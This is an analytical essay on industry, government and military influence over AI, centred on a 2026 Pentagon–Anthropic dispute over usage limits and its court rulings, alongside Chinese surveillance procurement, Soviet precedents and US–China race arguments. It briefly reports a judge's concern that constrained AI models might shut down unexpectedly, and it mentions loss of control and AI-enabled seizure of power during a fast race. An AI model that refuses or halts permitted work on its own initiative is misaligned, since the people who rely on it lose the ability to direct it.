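Large-scale hiring has moved AI research into companies. Industry was already "vacuuming up Ph.D.s" in 2015, in the words of The New Yorker. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020. Pay is one reason, but researchers motivated by curiosity rather than pay may go too, because companies, expecting a profit, have paid for the largest models and the most compute.

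Companies may also attract people who already agree with them. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in 2025 with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Lab researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models. But people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join a lab, and people who become too frightened of it, like Coxon, leave. These choices can shift a lab's average opinion even if nobody changes their mind.

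Inside a company, managers decide who gets compute. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured so far, spread over four years, to work out how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled for compute. His motives hadn't changed, and he went to Anthropic to do similar work. Managers can also use this power to favour safety, and companies now pay for a lot of alignment research that no university could afford.

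Managers also decide which research the public can read. In 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google staff. Google said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru objected and lost her job, though Google described her departure as a resignation. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay protects a commercial lead and keeps outsiders from checking the work in the meantime.

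*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, found that companies tended to attract highly cited researchers. The researchers' influence, measured roughly by citations, rose at first after they moved to industry, then declined the longer they stayed. They may have published less of their best work, or switched to working on products, which earn no citations.

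## Governments and armed forces as drivers of AI

A government can have good reasons to pay for AI that would lose money for any company. Suppose a military AI project costs $100 billion and would earn only $20 billion from customers, so no company would take it on. If the government thinks the project would make the country one percentage point less likely to lose a war, and that losing would cost $10 trillion, the extra security is worth $100 billion. Together with the $20 billion from customers, that makes the project worth $120 billion, which is $20 billion more than it costs.

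Security is the most obvious motive, but governments also want AI to help them control their own citizens, speed up economic growth and sometimes gain prestige, which was much of the reason for landing on the Moon. They can pursue these aims for years without selling anything, because taxpayers cover the costs. They can also work in secret, which is hard for a company that needs customers and investors. But a government has to deal with harms that a company can leave to others. If AI suddenly puts millions of people out of work, the government has to pay their benefits, and they may riot or vote it out.

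### Research money, orders and purchases

The US military has funded AI, directly and indirectly, for reasons that had little to do with profit. In the 1980s it paid for most American AI research, and Geoffrey Hinton has said he moved to Canada partly because he didn't want its money. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, also paid for the network that grew into the internet, where labs now find much of the text they train language models on.

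Governments can give companies orders, as the United States did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. They are also large customers. Some of the best evidence on the effects of their purchases comes from China, where police forces buy facial-recognition software from private firms. A firm that wins a police contract often gets access to video from street cameras. It can train its software on that video and then sell a version to shops that want to track their customers.

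*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether this access leads firms to produce more commercial software. It matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the official register of new software.

The researchers compared two groups of firms that had all won police contracts, so that the money, reputation and political connections a contract also brings would not distort the results. One group's first contracts came from areas with many surveillance cameras per person, and the other's came from areas with few, so the first group got much more data. Before the contracts, output in the two groups had followed similar trends. Over the next three years, after adjustment for trends common to all the firms, commercial releases rose by about 7.7 products at the firms with more data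 and 5.8 at the firms with less, a difference equal to 20.2% of earlier output. For government software, the difference was 2.9 products, or 51.9% of earlier output.

These figures count products without measuring their quality. The program that sorted the software by type of customer was right only 72% of the time. Still, the result is hard to explain by connections or money alone, since both groups had police customers.

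A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), looked at why the police were buying facial recognition software. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure usually varies), police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Unrest that the researchers could trace to the weather had a similar effect, which makes it less likely that something else, such as a booming local economy, caused both the unrest and the purchases. The software also seemed to work, since weather that usually brings out protesters led to less unrest where the police had already bought more of the software.

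Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese AI firms that won police contracts after unrest produced 48.6% more software within two years, including commercial software, and became three times as likely to start exporting. The state paid for the technology because it wanted control, and the firms then took it to other markets for profit. The researchers are careful not to claim that Chinese AI owes its success mainly to repression.

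Inventors respond to rewards from governments as well as private buyers, so demand from either can distort technology. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned in *Data-intensive innovation and the State*, an earlier version of the first study, that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but draw resources away from other uses and infringe on civil liberties.

### Anthropic's two limits

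American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For example, they could use Claude for offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

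That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anybody's life, so Amodei thought the law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that AI was still too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable.

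According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, limits on these uses would have barely restricted the Pentagon. But the Pentagon and Anthropic may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's compromise wording would have let the military ignore the limits whenever it liked.

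The Pentagon also objected to letting a supplier decide. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which a commander under attack would not have time to do.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to comply. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

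The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Amodei said the government had never applied that label to an American company.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions:

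| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Could the Pentagon call Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but not that it could punish the ones it rejected. She noted that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it, so the company had no obvious way to sabotage an operation. In its own memo, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Amodei "we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an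 example of a critic.

The appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that it was reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

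Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in Washington that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This seems right if the only worry is that Claude might refuse a task. The argument is weaker if the military depends on contractors who have built Claude into their own products, because the Pentagon might not know where it was relying on Claude.

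For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's ruling stops the government from applying the ban to other agencies or to contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the case.

### What the refusal cost

The $200 million agreement was small, equal to about 26 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. If the company had stood to lose only that, its refusal would be weak evidence about its motives.

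But Amodei knew about Hegseth's threats when he refused. Anthropic later told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. If it had estimated the loss at $3 billion and the chance that Hegseth would follow through at 50%, its expected loss from refusing would have been $1.5 billion. It could have avoided this risk by deleting two clauses that it had no technical means to enforce, since it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed.

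Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse. Some of its researchers might have left if it had given in, and it could hope that the courts would limit the damage, as they partly did. But its business customers don't seem to have pushed it to resist. After the designation, more than a hundred contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

The refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting advanced AI. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the ban, and Hegseth had already told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. A lab that gives up government business on principle keeps its own model out of uses it objects to, but unless its competitors also refuse, its decision mainly changes who gets the contract.

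The dispute counts against the expectation that governments will be more careful with AI than companies, since the government wanted to remove limits that the company wanted to keep. If the Pentagon had built Claude itself, no supplier could have objected. But the disagreement was about how to use AI, so it doesn't show whether a government would build more capable models as quickly as the labs do. There is also a good democratic argument that elected officials should decide how the military operates, even when a company's chief executive has better judgement. Congress could write the two limits into law, which would settle the matter without giving a supplier a veto.

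### Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl

The Soviet Union developed dangerous technology without a capitalist economy. It built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its income on research and development than the United States did. The lack of a profit motive did not make it careful either. In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, which killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed infected meat until 1992.

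In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test. Soviet engineers knew that the design could cause a power surge when operators tried to shut the reactor down, but they had neither fixed the flaw nor properly warned the operators. The test had started many hours late because the electricity grid needed the reactor's output that day, a kind of pressure that managers of commercial power stations also face.

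A reader of Lovely's 2024 article objected by citing the Soviet example and added that the Chinese state promotes AI for its own reasons. Lovely replied that companies mainly pursue profit, while governments have to balance growth and military strength against stability and popular support. Lovely therefore expected governments to want AGI less and be more willing to pay to make it safe.

This reply works well for job losses. Suppose an AI system replaces 2 million workers who each earned $50,000 and don't find new jobs. Employers and AI developers can share savings of up to $100 billion a year. If the government loses $10,000 in tax and pays $15,000 in benefits for each worker, its finances worsen by $50 billion a year. Even if all the savings became profit and the government taxed them at 20%, it would get back only $20 billion. The companies would gain a great deal, while the government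 would lose $30 billion a year and face the anger of the 2 million people who lost their jobs.

It works less well for dangers that a government can hide. Soviet officials could lie about Sverdlovsk for so long because no free press or independent court could make them tell the truth. They failed to hide Chernobyl only because the radiation reached Sweden. Mikhail Gorbachev, then the Soviet leader, later wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of his country's collapse, so even a dictatorship may be held to account for a disaster that becomes public.

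Lovely also thought it significant that the leading labs are all companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a government that can buy a model from a company, or threaten to use the law to take it, has little reason to build its own. If no company had built one, some governments might have tried.

Soviet history suggests that profit affects how quickly a technology like AI arrives. The Soviet Union's leaders badly wanted nuclear weapons and rockets, and it kept up with the United States in nuclear weapons and, for a long time, in rockets. But it fell years behind in computers, and from the late 1960s its main computer programme copied machines made by the American company IBM. IBM was selling computers to banks, airlines and insurers, and the income helped pay for the next generation of machines. Today's AI depends on decades of such sales, including sales of the video-game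 processors that made neural networks practical. Without the profit motive, the world could still have built dangerous AI, but probably much later.

### How commercial is Chinese AI?

China has both a powerful state and companies that seek profit. In 2017 its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it subsidises the industry. Yet Beraja and colleagues could find government contracts for only 1,095 of the 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms they studied, or about one in seven. Even those firms had, on average, released more commercial software than government software before their first contract.

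The Chinese state still controls much of what the country's AI firms need. Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said in 2019 that government agencies held 80% of the country's data. Owners also depend on the Communist Party's goodwill to keep their wealth and freedom. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, vanished from public view for months after he criticised financial regulators in 2020.

The state probably plays a smaller role in Chinese AI as a whole than in facial recognition, where the police want the product and also have the best data for training it. Language models learn mostly from text, much of which companies can collect themselves. Alibaba is a listed company and Moonshot raises money from private investors, so both have to think about returns much as American labs do. The Chinese government could still keep such companies going if investors lost interest, or stop them if their products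 threatened its control.

Lovely had seen, but not yet closely examined, claims that China's leaders care less about AGI than about narrower tools that help them stay in power, such as facial recognition. The police purchases fit those claims, but they don't rule out an interest in AGI, because the contracts ended in 2019, before large language models had become useful products.

### "If we slow down, China will win"

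American AI leaders have often used rivalry with China to argue for developing AI quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a newspaper article in which Altman argued that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

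This argument is convenient for the labs because it gives the government a reason to spare them strict rules and help them build data centres. It also supports limits on chip exports, which hold back the labs' Chinese competitors. But Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Giving up that revenue is better evidence of sincerity than supporting export limits, since that support costs Anthropic little.

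Even if the United States must stay ahead of China, not every safety rule is dangerous. Suppose American labs lead by eight months, and labs in both countries take nine months to build each generation of models. A rule that delays American labs once, by three months, reduces the lead to five months, but a rule that adds three months to every generation eliminates it during the third generation. The lead would last longer if Chinese labs learn from American models, because delaying American labs would then delay Chinese labs too.

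Katzke and Futerman make a more fundamental objection. The case for racing assumes that superintelligent AI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China believed this, it would have a reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building such a system. An advantage that large would require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Whoever controlled the system could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions. On these assumptions, the United States and China would both be better off if neither raced, provided each could check on the other.

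*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers with conflicting views on much of this. James Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, since the enemy could use decoys and other means of delivery, and nobody could test such an attack beforehand. If Fearon is right, coming second is much less dangerous than people who argue for racing assume. But Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe, so a false fear of losing could still start a race or a war.

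Sarah Kreps thinks that a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows what rivals can do. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that companies are already cutting corners on safety to keep up with competitors, and that countries have the same incentive. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage has a strong reason to keep its progress secret.

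Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that countries could verify a traditional arms control treaty, because military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. They propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel with common standards for distinguishing the two. They expect companies to join because members would get better access to government contracts and other lucrative markets. The Pentagon dispute shows a weakness in this plan. Governments would decide who gets those contracts, and could just as easily use them to demand fewer safeguards as more.
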